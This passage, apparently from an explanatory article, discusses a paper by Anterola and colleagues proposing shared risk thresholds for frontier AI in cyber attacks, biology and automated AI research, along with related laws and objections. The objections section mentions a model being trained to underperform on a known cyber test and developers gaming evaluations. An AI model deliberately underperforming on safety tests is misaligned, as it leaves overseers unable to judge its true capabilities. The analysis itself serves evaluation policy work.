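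|---|---|---|---|
| Free to download | 2 | $280 million | Yes |
| Open to the public through the developer | 1 | $140 million | Yes |
| Vetted customers only | 0.1 | $14 million | No |

To get below the cut-off, the developer would have to reduce exposure to about 36% of the public level (50 divided by 140).

This method is useful mainly because analysts have to write down their assumptions, so everyone can see which one they disagree about. But the formula doesn't determine who is right or where the cut-off should be.

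### Cyber attacks: workable but uncertain

Anterola and colleagues think their approach is workable for cyber attacks because records of past crime provide a starting point. They estimate that cybercrime costs the world about $500 billion a year, with a 90% interval from $100 billion to $1 trillion, and calculate that a model as capable as Claude Mythos Preview would add about $68 billion a year if it were open to the public. They use $1 billion as a reference point, a figure taken from American state law. To bring the added cost below that figure, a developer would have to cut exposure to about 1.5% of the public level.

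Anterola and colleagues present these figures as illustrations. They chose most of the inputs themselves, including the effect of each kind of release, and assumed that AI gives defenders no help. On the other hand, their total counts only the extra attacks that AI makes possible and leaves out any improvement in attacks that criminals would have made anyway.

A bigger problem is that the total hardly depends on the capability being tested. About 73% of the $68 billion comes from common crimes such as phishing and email fraud. By the paper's calculation, a model that never completed the UK institute's simulated network attack would still add about $50 billion, or 50 times the reference figure. A developer couldn't use this calculation to decide which models need stronger safeguards, because far weaker models would also exceed the reference figure.

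The proposed minimum threshold therefore relies on task completion, not the dollar figures. A model crosses it by completing the 32-step network attack at least once in a number of attempts that the testers fix in advance, using no more than 100 million tokens per attempt. The token limit matters because models succeed more often when they can use more tokens.

Anterola and colleagues cite 2 successes in 10 for GPT-5.5, from OpenAI's system card, and 6 in 10 for Mythos Preview, for which an earlier evaluation found 3 in 10. All three results are above zero, so both models would have crossed the threshold whichever evaluation a developer used. Anthropic would then have had to strengthen its safeguards on the same evidence as OpenAI.

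The rule has a statistical flaw, however. It requires the lower end of the confidence interval to be above zero, which is meant to prevent one lucky attempt from deciding the verdict. But with the type of interval the paper specifies, a single success is always enough. For example, one success in ten attempts gives a lower end of about 0.25%. The verdict therefore depends heavily on the number of attempts. A model that succeeds 5% of the time has a 40% chance of crossing the threshold in 10 attempts and a 92% chance in 50. Developers would have to agree on the number of attempts, not just announce it beforehand.

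Anterola and colleagues also propose higher levels, for finding unknown flaws and for breaking into hardened systems without human help. If these levels weren't added, every leading model would soon be above the threshold, and it could no longer be used to tell them apart.

### Biology: too little evidence for a number

The same method doesn't produce a number for biological weapons. Sophisticated biological attacks are too rare for anyone to observe how many people attempt one in a normal year, how often they succeed or how much harm a successful attack does. Experts can estimate these quantities, but there are too few attacks to check the estimates against.

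Anterola and colleagues found no available test that still has room for scores to rise, that outsiders have validated, and that covers the whole path from planning to attack. The network attack simulation comes much closer to meeting all three conditions for cyber.

Even the structure of the calculation is uncertain. If an attacker must get through every stage, one very difficult stage keeps the overall chance low, however much a model helps with the others. But some stages can have several routes. If a stage has three independent routes, each with a 10% chance of working, an attacker who can try them all has a 27% chance of getting through, so an analyst who considered only one route would underestimate the risk.

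The paper instead describes a future threshold. Experts would estimate how much a model helps at each stage of an attack, and a computer simulation would combine their estimates, including their uncertainty. A model would cross the threshold if its effect on the overall chance of success exceeded an agreed ratio, perhaps 2, at the 90th percentile of the simulated results. This rule is cautious because a model could cross the threshold even if most of the simulations showed less than a doubling. The model would also have to help at the stages that now hold attackers back, so a high score on a written test wouldn't be enough.

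### AI research: a measure that is ready to use

For the automation of AI research, Anterola and colleagues measure not harm but the pace of progress. A model would cross their threshold if it caused progress at least five times as fast as the past trend for at least three months. They measure progress with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines the results of many tests into one score.

They tried this on Mythos Preview, using Anthropic's version of the index. The model scored 161, 16 points higher than Claude Opus 4.5, which was released 134 days earlier, for a rate of about 44 points a year. Anthropic's models had improved by about 16 points a year between Claude 3 Opus and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, so the new pace was about 2.7 times the earlier one, below the fivefold threshold.

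The same calculation would have put Mythos Preview above a twofold cut-off. The model wouldn't necessarily have crossed Anthropic's own threshold, which applies to a doubling plausibly due in large part to automation. The index can't show whether automation was the cause, since more computing power also raises scores. Anterola and colleagues reply that unusually fast progress may justify extra precautions whatever its cause, because it makes the other risks grow faster.

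This measure is the most usable of the three because an outsider with the scores and release dates can repeat the calculation. But it detects acceleration only after it has happened, so by the time the index shows a fivefold acceleration, the company already has a model that may speed up the next round of research even more.

### What the law requires

California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish a framework explaining how they define and assess their thresholds for catastrophic risk. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, also requires large developers to publish their safety plans. According to Anterola and colleagues, both laws define catastrophic risk as the risk of contributing to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people or to more than $1 billion in damage.

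That sets a scale of harm, but neither law specifies how much uplift a model must contribute or a reference year for measuring it. SB 53 does contain part of a baseline, because its definition of catastrophic risk excludes information publicly available in a similar form from a source other than an AI model. A developer therefore can't use this exception to excuse a dangerous answer just because a competitor's chatbot would also give it. But the exception concerns information, and much of the argument over biology is about whether a model's guidance adds anything to what is already public.

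The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which developers can voluntarily sign to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act, goes further in requiring justification. Signatories must define measurable levels of risk, based at least partly on what a model can do, and justify how they decide that a risk is acceptable. But the code doesn't set a common baseline or a size of uplift either. OpenAI could keep comparing models with the tools of 2021 while another company compared them with today's, as long as each explained its choice.

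These laws make it easier to hold a developer to its own wording, but they could also make vague or lenient wording more attractive. As Anterola and colleagues point out, California can penalise a developer for failing to follow its own framework, but not for missing a shared minimum, because there isn't one. A company that sets a strict numerical threshold and then ignores it therefore faces more legal risk than one that promised only to use its judgment. The paper suggests that the European code or a successor to SB 53 could eventually make a common threshold enforceable, but a public body would need the power to inspect developers' evidence.

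### Objections to common standards

Some people worry that a fixed number will encourage developers to focus on passing the test instead of reducing the risk. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* cites Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure becomes less reliable once people treat it as a target. For example, a company could train a model to do badly on a known cyber test, or compare its model with an unusually capable control group. McCaslin and colleagues note that Volkswagen manipulated emissions tests of its diesel cars even though the limits were public and legally binding.

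The research threshold would be easy to manipulate because it depends on release dates. If a model gained 28 points in four months, its pace would be about 5.1 times the earlier trend. Delaying the release by a month would lower the measured pace to 4.1 times, although the model would be just as capable. Anterola and colleagues recognise this problem and suggest that auditors may need to see models before release.

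Secret test questions and outside testers would make manipulation harder. Without a fixed number, a developer can interpret an awkward result generously. Outsiders have some chance of catching a company that delays a release or picks a strange control group, but much less chance of showing that a "holistic judgment" was biased. The risk of manipulation is therefore more a reason to supervise the tests than to avoid fixed numbers.

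Another objection is that detailed reports could help attackers. A full set of weapons-related questions, with good answers, would be dangerous to publish. STREAM allows developers to black out such material or give it to an independent body, such as a government AI institute, which then confirms in the report what it has seen. The second option works only if that body has the expertise and independence to disagree with the developer. The details that most often reverse a verdict are the cut-offs, the number of participants, the control group's score and the error bars, and publishing these would probably not help someone build a weapon.

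The hardest objection to answer is that a standard acceptable to every company may be too weak. Anterola and colleagues chose the fivefold figure for AI research because it is compatible with all three companies' wording. Their future biological threshold focuses on attacks with mass casualties, and they admit that it would miss attacks that kill well over the 50 people specified in California's law. They reply that the standard is only a minimum and that companies may keep stricter thresholds. They also expect a minimum to reduce the pressure on careful companies to match careless ones.

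The effect of a shared threshold depends on what each company already has. A shared cyber threshold would have added a requirement for Anthropic, which had no cyber threshold. In AI research, Anthropic already has a twofold threshold, and a fivefold industry standard would give it a defensible reason to loosen that threshold.
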